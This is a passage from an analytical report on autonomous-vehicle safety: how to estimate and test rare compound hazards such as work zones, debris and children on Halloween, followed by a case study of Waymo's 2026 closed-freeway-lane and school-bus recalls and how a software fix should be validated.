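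The estimate also depends on how close together the conditions must be, since a mile can have a ladder at one end and children at the other. Suppose all three must lie within the same tenth of a mile, and each takes up little space. The rate of each condition per stretch is then a tenth of its rate per mile, and the product of the three rates is a thousandth as large. Since a mile has ten stretches, this gives one encounter in 500 million miles if the conditions are independent. Fleet logs that record positions would be a better basis for this estimate than any assumption. The estimates below use whole miles.

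### Halloween deaths

*Pedestrian Fatalities Associated With Halloween in the United States* (Staples, Yip and Redelmeier, 2018) compared 42 Halloween evenings with the evenings one week before and one week after. There were 608 pedestrian deaths on the Halloween evenings and 851 on the 84 comparison evenings (WPR, *Studies show pedestrian fatalities are much higher Halloween especially among children*). Among children aged 4 to 8, deaths were ten times as high on Halloween. Nearly all the extra deaths were of children or young adults (Advancing Health, *Pedestrian fatalities increase on Halloween, particularly among children*).

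The CDC, the US public health agency, had found a smaller ratio for older children. A Washington Post analysis also found a smaller ratio for everyone under 18 (*Halloween is the deadliest day of the year for child pedestrians*, Bangor Daily News, 2019). The table converts all three sets of figures to averages per evening or day.

| Source | Deaths counted | Halloween | Other days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
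| Staples and colleagues | All ages, 5 pm to midnight, 1975–2016 | 14.5 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| CDC | Ages 5–14, 4 pm to 10 pm, 1975–1996 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Bangor Daily News | Under 18, whole day, 2004–2018 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

Later studies cast some doubt on the figure for all ages. WPR describes a 2021 study that compared holidays with the two weeks around them and found no significant rise in deaths on Halloween. WPR suggests this is because deaths were already high throughout October, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since Staples and colleagues also compared Halloween with nearby evenings. Another 2021 study found that deaths rose by 23% when Halloween fell on a Friday, relative to other Fridays, but fell by 4% when it was a Saturday. The evidence for a rise is much stronger for young children than for pedestrians in general.

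Deaths depend on how many children are near the road and on the danger to each, so these ratios don't measure the number of children alone. A tenfold rise in deaths could come from five times as many children at twice the usual danger or, if drivers slow down, from 20 times as many at half the usual danger. The data therefore support the direction of the assumed factor but cannot confirm its size.

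The time of evening also matters. *Pediatric Traffic Injuries on Halloween in the United Kingdom* (Hsu, Wiratama and colleagues, 2021) reports 373 child casualties between 5 pm and 6 pm on Halloween from 1990 to 2017, and 144 between 8 pm and 9 pm, a fall of 61%. On ordinary weekdays the fall between the same hours was 25%. Halloween injuries between 5 pm and 6 pm were also more severe than those on other days, with no clear difference after 6 pm. If American children keep similar hours, a factor of 10 is probably too high for a scene set at 8 pm.

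### Night work and debris

Darkness and lane closures are also correlated. The Federal Highway Administration's *Advancing Nighttime Work Zone Safety* explains that US road agencies are moving more work to the night to reduce daytime delays. About half of the fatal work-zone crashes in 2023 happened at night. An estimate that used the closure rate from daytime logs would therefore be too low for the evening.

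For human drivers, a lane closure does not seem to raise crash risk by a larger proportion at night than by day. The National Academies reported that closing lanes for active work raised a motorist's crash risk by about 66% by day and 61% at night, with wide variation between projects. This may not hold for an ADS, since two of the three detectors in the German motorway tests lost more performance at night when they had no work-zone training.

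The link between closures and debris is harder to measure. In New York freeway data from 2000 to 2005, published by the National Academies, "debris/other" accounted for 9.2% of daytime crashes at lane closures and 12.1% of those at night. Rear-end crashes were much less common at night, which raises the share of every other category. Among the other crashes, "debris/other" accounted for about 22% both by day and at night, so the data don't show that darkness makes drivers hit more debris.

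AAA Foundation's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that debris was a factor in 319,724 police-reported US crashes from 2018 to 2023, or about 53,000 a year. That is just under 1% of the roughly 6 million crashes police report each year on all roads, compared with at least 9% at New York's lane closures. The difference makes a factor of 5 plausible, but the support is weak because the New York category includes construction materials and other objects, and because these are shares of crashes rather than miles.

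A direct count would be better, but the AAA Foundation excluded reports of debris in work zones, which would have shown the overlap. Its researchers read 901 Michigan police reports, worked out what share of suspected cases really involved debris, and applied those shares to national data. ATSSA's *New statistics show decline in work zone fatalities* reports 850 work zone deaths in 2024. Debris elsewhere kills about 72 people a year, but neither figure shows how many deaths involved both a work zone and debris.

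Crash data also omit nearly all encounters with debris. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, with one debris crash per 60 million miles. If 0.1% of miles have debris, only one encounter in 60,000 ends in a reported crash.

The AAA Foundation's figures are more useful for estimating how much harm a failure does. Crashes that happened after a driver avoided an object made up 11% of debris crashes but 49% of the deaths, or almost eight times as many deaths per crash as other debris crashes. Drivers may swerve mostly at high speed, which would explain part of the difference. The difference is still a good reason to scrutinize a planner's swerves more than its stops.

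### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has met the combination n times without failing. If it fails in a share p of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons who report no complications use this rule whenever n is above 30.

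Showing that a car fails in fewer than 1% of encounters therefore takes about 300 encounters without a failure. If the combination occurs once per million miles, that means driving 300 million miles. The Halloween version occurs once per 100,000 miles driven on Halloween evenings, so it takes 30 million of those miles, which the fleet of 4,000 cars would need 150 years to drive. If the car fails once, the requirement rises from 300 encounters to about 474.

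The car also has to stay the same while the encounters are collected. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list post about proving safety by mileage, Koopman points out that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. A developer that updates its software every few weeks will never collect 300 encounters with one version. It can argue that an update didn't change the relevant behaviour, but it needs separate evidence for that.

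A simulator can run 300 encounters in minutes. The rule then gives an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator, and only if the tester drew the encounters at random, in the proportions in which they occur on the road. The 256 tests designed for the Halloween scene instead cover combinations evenly, so passing all of them would not show that the failure rate is below 3/256.

The bound is also easy to misuse. A combination a car has met three times without failing could have a very high failure rate, while one it has met 3,000 times without failing has a bound of 0.1%. A developer who ranks problems by their bounds will work on the combinations it has tested least, even though these may be harmless. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire in further calculations, and argues that it is better to be candid than conservative. *Estimating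 Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounded probabilities compounds the pessimism.

The alternative is to start from a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on what is already known. If engineers judge that their track and simulation results are equivalent to 200 road encounters without a failure, another 100 real encounters without a failure bring the 95% bound to about 1%. This sensibly uses evidence that the rule of three leaves out, but the result depends heavily on the figure of 200. If the simulator makes the child in black too easy to detect, its results may provide almost no evidence of how the vehicle performs on the road.

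### The heavy tail

This section has so far dealt with combinations that somebody listed. Koopman's heavy-tail argument concerns the ones nobody listed. In his example from the first section, a billion test miles expose every kind of surprise if there are 100 kinds, but hardly any if there are 100,000. His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may not work if the tail is heavy.

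The argument can be made more general. Suppose a kind of surprise occurs λ times per mile and the developer tests for T miles. The chance of never meeting it is e^(−λT). If engineers perfectly fix every kind they meet, the remaining rate of surprises is

R = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢT)

summed over all kinds. Common kinds contribute little because testing finds them, and extremely rare kinds contribute little individually because they hardly ever occur. The largest contribution comes from a kind with λ = 1/T, which testing would meet once on average, and it equals 0.37/T.

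After a billion miles, no single kind of surprise can add more than 0.37 surprises per billion miles. If surprises still arrive once per million miles, at least 2,700 kinds must remain unfixed. Combinations could easily supply that many, even if single strange objects might not. The 347 hazards in Czarnecki's catalogue form nearly 7 million triples, and if just one in a thousand of those is both possible and troublesome, that gives about 6,900 kinds.

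A developer can use its own logs to estimate how heavy the tail is. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, approximates the rate at which new kinds of surprise will appear by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the miles driven. In Koopman's scenario with 100,000 kinds, about 990 would appear exactly once in a billion miles, giving the correct rate of roughly one new kind every million miles. In the scenario with 100 kinds, almost certainly none would appear only once. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide surprises into kinds, so it is most useful for following one developer's record over time.

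Koopman doubts that collecting more data will be enough in the foreseeable future, partly because the world keeps changing. He thinks the right goal is to catch enough edge cases for people to accept the risk from the rest, rather than to catch every one. He says this is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are a problem for training as well as for testing. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use "curse of rarity" to mean the difficulty of learning from events so rare that most data contain almost no information about them. Driving also has the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

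An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), gives the mathematics. A neural network learns by repeatedly estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its internal values. Let X be one training sample's contribution to that estimate, and let ρ be the share of samples that are critical to safety. Liu and Feng assume that ordinary samples contribute zero on average. Individual contributions still vary, so ordinary samples add noise to the estimate but no signal.

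Setting the contributions of ordinary samples to zero leaves the average unchanged and removes the noise. If σ₁² is the variance with every sample and σ₂² the variance with only the critical ones counted, then

σ₁² ≥ σ₂²/ρ

With one critical sample in a million, ordinary training needs at least a million times as many samples for the same precision. This assumes that critical samples affect the gradient about as strongly as ordinary ones. If a near miss with a child typically changes the gradient ten times as much as an ordinary sample, the advantage shrinks by a factor of 100, to 10,000.

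The obvious remedy is to train mainly on critical samples, but someone has to identify them first. Liu and Feng warn against using crashes alone, since training also requires near misses in which the car did the right thing. Parts of a crash recording may be irrelevant, such as the seconds before anything went wrong. The critical samples for a compound case may look ordinary, so a search for crashes and strange objects could easily miss a clip of a worker holding a sign at night.

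### Importance sampling

The searches described earlier find failures but do not show how often they would happen on the road. Importance sampling estimates that rate with far fewer tests than random sampling. The tester deliberately makes dangerous conditions common, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this. If a situation x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

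(1/n) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where the sum includes only the tests that the car failed.

If a child steps out at the last moment in one of every 1,000 encounters with the Halloween scene, and the car hits the child half the time but never fails otherwise, the true failure rate is 0.05%. In 200 random tests, a child would probably never step out. If the tester instead makes a child step out in half of the 200 tests, the car should fail about 50. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/200, or 0.05%. Random sampling would need about 133,000 tests to be as precise.

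The method fails badly if the tester makes the wrong conditions common. If the car also fails to detect dinosaur costumes and no test includes one, the estimate omits those failures, however many tests the tester runs. If costumes appear in tests but much less often than on real Halloweens, one failure can have enough weight to dominate the estimate.

The variance can also grow exponentially with the number of variables, as Liu and Feng note in the 2022 version of their paper, and this is why most of these methods handle only short stretches of driving with a few moving objects. Suppose that each of several independent conditions has a probability of 10% on the road and 50% in the tests. A test's weight is multiplied by 0.2 for each condition present and by 1.8 for each one absent. Each condition that has no effect on the failure therefore multiplies the average squared weight by 1.64. Eight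 such conditions raise it by a factor of 52, and 20 raise it by a factor of about 20,000, enough to cancel most of the benefit.

A tester can avoid much of this by changing only the conditions that affect the outcome, if the tester knows which ones those are. The movement of road users is harder to simplify. If five of them each make ten small choices a second, a 20-second scene has 1,000 variables.

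Importance sampling does not solve the problem of joint frequency either, because the weights require p(x), the probability of the whole combination on the road. With the rates used above, a tester who calculated p(x) by assuming independence would underestimate the contribution of a Halloween failure by a factor of 50.

### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, the source of the term "triggering condition", classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. The developer has to reduce the risk from known unsafe scenarios, look for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. Czarnecki points out that the standard gives examples of hazards but no systematic method for finding others. A developer could therefore follow the standard carefully and still not consider a scenario that combines a ladder, a lane closure and a child.

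UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It contains long lists of hazards to consider and guidance on judging whether the argument is complete. According to Czarnecki, it focuses mainly on hazards from the system and the quality of the assurance process, and does not catalogue everything that can happen on a road. It sets no maximum failure rate. This flexibility suits unknown hazards, but an assessor has to notice when an argument relies on multiplying rates as if they were independent when they are not.

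Regulators mostly compare the vehicle with a good human driver, as in the UN rules of June 2026 and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which refers to "careful and competent" drivers. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires an ADS to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in its ODD, and the obstacles it must detect include debris and lost loads. US federal law relies mainly on manufacturers certifying their own vehicles and on recalls for defects that pose an unreasonable risk.

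These rules leave open whether a combination is foreseeable just because each of its parts is. An estimate of how often the parts occur together can help answer that. A developer has some excuse for not preparing for the Halloween scene if it is expected once in 25 years across a fleet, but none if it is expected twice every Halloween.

The EU regulation also gives an indicative overall limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 20 mph, that is one death per 200 million miles. A combination that occurs once per million miles would occur 200 times in that distance. If it is to account for no more than 1% of the deaths allowed, it can cause at most one death in 20,000 encounters. By the rule of three, showing this from encounters alone would take 60,000 of them without a death, or 60 billion miles of driving. No developer can drive that far, so approval has to depend on tests,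 simulation and argument.

### Good averages and rare failures

In 2025 Waymo reported that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its fleet had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than its benchmark for human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that the crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Despite the falling average, California found a specific danger on freeways and barred Waymo from driving on them.

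An average over that distance contains very little information about the Halloween scene. If a quarter of the miles were driven in the evening, spread evenly over the year, about 39,000 fell on Halloween evenings, and the expected number of encounters is only 0.4. The version without costumes or crowds would be expected about 14 times in the 14 million evening miles. A car that failed in nearly 20% of those encounters would still have a 5% chance of getting through all 14 without a failure.

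In his mailing-list post, Koopman also objects that human crash rates vary so much with conditions that a company can choose a flattering baseline, for example by comparing its driving in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones. He adds that people care about how risk is distributed, and that a fleet could reduce injuries overall while increasing them for one group, such as children near roadworks.

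The best reply is that the fleet should be judged by total harm. Suppose that over 10 million evening miles, human drivers would injure ten pedestrians and a robotaxi fleet would injure one. The fleet would meet the combination about ten times in that distance. Even if its one injury happened in one of those encounters, a failure rate of one in ten, replacing the fleet with human drivers would raise injuries from one to ten. Keeping the fleet off the road until it could handle every combination would cause far more injuries than it prevented.

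This is a convincing argument for letting the fleet operate, provided the comparison with human drivers is fair, but it gives little reason to drive past the ladder on Halloween. The company can route its cars around a lane closure on a street full of children and still keep nearly all of the benefit, though each rerouted trip takes a few minutes longer.

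## Checking a fix on the road: Waymo and closed freeway lanes in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. The company updated their software in June, but the robotaxis drove into closed lanes again in the autumn. Because Waymo had to describe the defect and the remedy in public recall filings, outsiders can compare what the update was meant to do with what happened afterwards.

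### Thirteen entries on three days

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. According to Waymo's later filing with NHTSA, its Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them.

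Waymo's cars were back on freeways by 18 May, when seven of them in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a trip that month in which his car sped up in a construction zone and police chased it. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

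The committee restricted freeway driving again after meeting on 19 May. On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct recall 26E035, which covered all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation ADS that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

The 13 entries happened on only three days. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one car enters a closed lane by mistake, the next car to reach it will probably do the same. If Waymo had learned of the first entry within minutes, it could have routed other cars away from that stretch. The filing does not give the times or exact locations of the seven Bay Area entries, so it is unclear whether a quick warning would have prevented any of them.

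### Two possible faults

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the ramp-closure signs. In the Bay Area, Waymo said, the ADS gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

If a car recognised the zone but gave another hazard priority, then its perception software worked and its planner chose badly. For example, a car driving beside a row of cones might have a truck drift towards it. A planner that gives the closure little weight will treat the closed lane as the safest space on the road because it is empty. This would be a compound edge case, like the ladder beside the closed lane in the Halloween scene.

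If the car failed to recognise the zone, better priorities in the planner would not have kept it out of the lane. "And/or" also allows for both faults, in the same car or in different ones. Waymo did not disclose which hazards the cars were avoiding or how many of the seven had each fault. It also left the form's cause field blank.

### What the June update changed

The 17 June version of Waymo's filing described the remedy only in general terms. The version submitted to NHTSA on 2 July listed the changes in the table below. The side effects in the last column are inferences and do not appear in the filing.

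| Change | Purpose | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Keep cars out of closures they had missed | Mistaking barrels stored on the shoulder for a closure |
| More priority for construction zones over other hazards | Stop cars from using a closed lane to avoid something else | Hitting debris when an empty closed lane was the safer choice |
| Lower speed when the car may be in a zone | Give the car and the workers more time to react | Slowing in fast traffic after a false alarm |
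| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a zone | Make it easier for police to stop or redirect the car | Stopping for a parked police car when traffic should keep moving |
| Better identification of planned closures | Keep cars away from closures like those in Phoenix | Longer routes around closures that have already ended |
| More remote assistance after an entry | Help the car get out | Bad advice from an agent who cannot see the whole zone |

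The change in priorities is the hardest to get right. In the earlier example of weighted penalties, hitting the ladder added 50 points and entering the closed lane added 30, so a car that could not stop entered the lane. Raising the lane penalty to 60 would keep the car out of the lane, but the car would then hit the ladder even if the lane were empty.

Half of the changes sensibly assume that a car will sometimes enter a closure anyway. Slowing from 65 mph to 45 mph would cut the stopping distance on a dry road from about 85 metres to about 44, under the braking assumptions used for the Halloween scene. But the car slows down only if it detects that it may be in a construction zone. A car that missed the closure on the way in could also miss it from inside, although workers and equipment would give it more clues.

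Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June. The filing does not specify whether only updated cars used freeways between 25 and 29 June. It also contains no test results or criterion for deciding that the cars were ready. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported on 29 July that freeway rides for passengers had returned, more than a month after Waymo began to resume freeway driving. The gap suggests that Waymo first drove the updated cars on freeways without paying passengers, a sensible precaution.

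### The autumn entries

Rivers, citing the documents for a new recall, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo had changed its cars' operating limits three days before the last three incidents to reduce their exposure to freeway closures. These three are the most troubling because the cars drove through coned-off roadworks despite the change.

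California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives a different date for when three cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Its spokesperson told Kelety (2026), for *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, that it happened on 5 November.

Both dates can be right if the Burlingame cars are among the eight earlier incidents and three other cars entered a closure on 9 November. The DMV has not publicly mentioned the later group, perhaps because those incidents happened in another state or because the department had not yet heard of them. Alternatively, one date may be wrong and both accounts may describe the same three cars. The cars may then have entered the closure before the change in operating limits, in which case the incidents would not show that the change failed.

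On 6 November a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a police traffic break. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which creates a gap ahead where crews can work on the road (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The California Highway Patrol was holding traffic so that debris could be cleared, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, and several officers had to block it with their cars.

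A traffic break closes a road without cones, signs or a fixed location, so better recognition of construction zones would not necessarily help. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo described that improvement as applying when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. If the car on I-280 did not detect a possible construction zone, the improvement may not have taken effect. This is an inference from the wording of the filing, because Waymo has not published an explanation of the incident. It is also unclear whether the eight incidents include this one.

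### California's order and the second recall

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, in an order made public six days later. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May entries.

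The order has no end date. Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and the DMV will then decide whether they can return. The department has not published a required number of tests or a maximum failure rate. It can therefore consider evidence it did not expect, but neither Waymo nor the public knows how much evidence would be enough.

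Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) on the day of the order, according to Kelety. It continues to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086 for closed freeway lanes and a separate recall for officers' hand signals. Recall 26E086 covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- or sixth-generation systems, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth generation. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

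Waymo told Engadget that the two recalls were "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company points to its low overall crash rates and reports that none of the closed-lane incidents behind recall 26E086 caused a collision or an injury.

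The lack of collisions is evidence in Waymo's favour, because a car that enters a closed lane can still detect and avoid the people in it. But 11 incidents are too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if each had an independent 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 11 did. Road workers also rely on the closure when they decide where to stand and when to turn their backs on traffic. It is also harder to call the incidents "isolated" after 13 entries in the spring and 11 more incidents in the autumn.

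### What is known about the causes

The filings for the June recall show that cars entered closed lanes, and they list the two kinds of fault Waymo identified and the changes it made. News accounts of the November recall documents show that closed-lane incidents happened after the fleet had received the update, but do not establish why.

The update may have worked for closures like those in May but not for slightly different ones. A later software release may have weakened the fix, or the sixth-generation cars may have had a separate fault. The fleet may also have encountered more closures. Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September, and recall 26E086 covers 16% more vehicles than the June recall. Without the number of closures the cars encountered in each period, nobody outside the company can calculate whether the rate of entries rose or fell.

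Infobae's general explanation is that sudden changes to a road can make it differ from the detailed map the car carries. That could explain some entries, but Infobae does not link it to any particular one. In June, Koopman asked in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning had made fixes harder to get right. Engineers often correct a mistake in such a system by adding training examples, and the correction may not extend to situations that look different. No public evidence answers Koopman's question.

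His criticism of the process is better supported. He argued that the repeated failures cast doubt on how Waymo validates its quick fixes, and asked why the company did not file them as recalls from the start. The autumn entries, five months later, strengthened his case. A quick fix can still be the right first step because it can protect people sooner than a fully tested one, but the company may then treat installing it as proof that the problem is solved.

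### The school-bus update

Waymo had faced a similar problem with school buses. Recall 25E084, filed in December 2025, concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained this fault much more clearly, tracing it in the filing published by NHTSA to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September.

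The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The fault came from the combination of the existing feature and the new prediction method. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new method may well have been better in other situations.

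Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. It chose a fix on 30 October and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It counted 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that November, after Waymo had reported updating the software.

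In the January 2026 case described earlier, a remote agent wrongly told a car that a bus had no active signals. The car had stopped and asked for help, so the fault in the recall was probably not responsible. Later violations therefore need separate analysis. But the children boarding the bus faced the same danger, so a developer needs both to check whether the original fault is gone and to count every car that illegally passes a bus, whatever the cause.

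On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's statement that "a majority of incidents" happened after the remedy date. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

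The update could have reduced incidents even though "a majority" came after it, because the later period was much longer. About eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update. Assuming the incidents NHTSA counted after the update span 35 school weeks, 81% of all incidents would fall in the later period if the weekly rate had stayed the same (35 ÷ 43). If only just over half did, the weekly rate fell by about 77%, and the rate per mile fell by more if the fleet was driving more.

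The actual share is not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total confidential, and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo's record since March is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure because they depend on a camera or a witness recording the car and on someone deciding to issue a ticket.

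The recall would not meet its aim if cars still passed buses because of the same fault, even if the rate fell sharply. The more useful result of NHTSA's query will be how many later incidents had the old cause, how many had a new one, and how many followed a human mistake.

### Restricting the ODD while the fix is unproven

A developer can narrow the ODD to exclude the conditions in which a fault appears, so that cars avoid those conditions while it works on a fix without rushing. Waymo did this for freeways in May and again in November. Federal regulators accept such a restriction as an interim remedy. In its letter about Waymo's flood recall, NHTSA acknowledged the limits on where and when the cars could drive, but still required an amended report describing the final remedy.

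A restriction works only if the company can reliably tell when it applies. Waymo can tell from a map, before a trip begins, whether a route uses a freeway. But the limits it introduced on 6 November were meant to reduce exposure to closures, so they probably depended on knowing where the closures were. If the reported dates are right, these limits failed within three days. The flood restrictions had a similar weakness, since they relied partly on weather information and cars still got stuck in Atlanta.

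The broader restriction has greater drawbacks. Without freeways, trips can take longer and become more expensive, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The cars also spend more time on city streets, where they meet more pedestrians, so a long ban could move some of the risk from road workers to other people. This is a reason to work quickly towards reopening, though reopening still requires evidence that the fix works.

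In the school bus case, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils were being picked up and dropped off. On 24 November 2025, NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to the NTSB, the January incident took place at about 7:55 am on a school day, so Waymo had not stopped driving citywide at those times. A halt of a few hours each school day would have been easy to enforce and would have prevented most violations while the company checked its update.

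For the Halloween scene, a developer could tell its cars to avoid "lane closures with children in the road", but a car might not detect the child in black until it had reached the scene. Keeping cars away from every street with known roadworks between 4 pm and 10 pm on 31 October would be safer. Some cars would still encounter emergency closures, so some risk would remain.

### How to judge a fix

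The assessor should begin by reproducing the failure in simulation with the old software. For the Bay Area entries, this means rebuilding the cones, the traffic and whatever hazard the car was avoiding, then confirming that the old version enters the closed lane. If it doesn't, the simulation is missing something that mattered, and a successful run with the new version is only weak evidence that the fix works.

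Testing a fix for an intermittent failure again requires repeated runs. If the old software enters the closed lane in 10% of runs, the new software must complete 29 runs without entering it before the chance that unchanged software would do the same falls below 5%.

Passing the original scene shows only that the engineers have fixed that scene. The assessor should next vary the gaps between cones and the behaviour of nearby traffic, remove some cones, and add darkness, rain or debris. Some variations should close the road in other ways, such as with a ramp sign, a row of barrels or a police traffic break. Hiding some of these variations from the engineers who write the fix helps prevent them from tuning the software to the tests.

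The assessor should then look for new errors caused by the fix. Testing only the part of the software that changed is not enough, because the school-bus fault appeared when a change to prediction altered the effect of a feature elsewhere. After an update that gives closures more priority, the assessor should check whether the car brakes suddenly beside cones that don't mark a closure, hits debris it used to avoid, or refuses to enter a closed lane when a worker directs it there. In the Halloween scene, this last error could leave the car stuck in front of the ladder.

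Road driving with trained staff behind the wheel can then test the fix on closures that nobody thought to simulate. The results are easy to overstate. Suppose the test cars pass freeway closures 1,000 times a day, but there are only 20 different closures, with a new set each day. If no car enters a closure in 15 days, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one entry in 5,000 passes (3 ÷ 15,000).

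That figure treats every pass as independent, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. There were 300 closures, and counting those instead of passes means up to 1% of closures could still confuse the cars. At 20 new closures a day, the fleet could encounter a confusing one every five days, and several cars might enter it before anyone intervened. The clusters in April and May suggest closures are the better unit to count.

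The developer and the regulator should agree on the required evidence before the tests begin. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good, or to explain away an entry as unusual. They could, for example, require the cars to pass 1,000 different freeway closures without entering one, with minimum numbers at night, in rain and with police present. By the rule of three, that result would lower the upper bound on the entry rate to 0.3%, which may still be too high for a large fleet. The right figures depend on how much risk the regulator will accept. Once the cars meet the requirement, they could return to freeways in stages, first at quiet times without passengers.

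The same agreement should state what would take the cars off freeways again. The rule should be strict, because workers in a closed lane should not have to wait for a pattern to emerge. A single entry into a closed lane could then stop thousands of useful trips and might have an innocent explanation, but the company can investigate within days. If Waymo had decided in June to suspend driverless freeway driving after any single entry until it found the cause, the first entry in October would have triggered the rule. That could have prevented most of the later ones, if the company had recognised the first one promptly.
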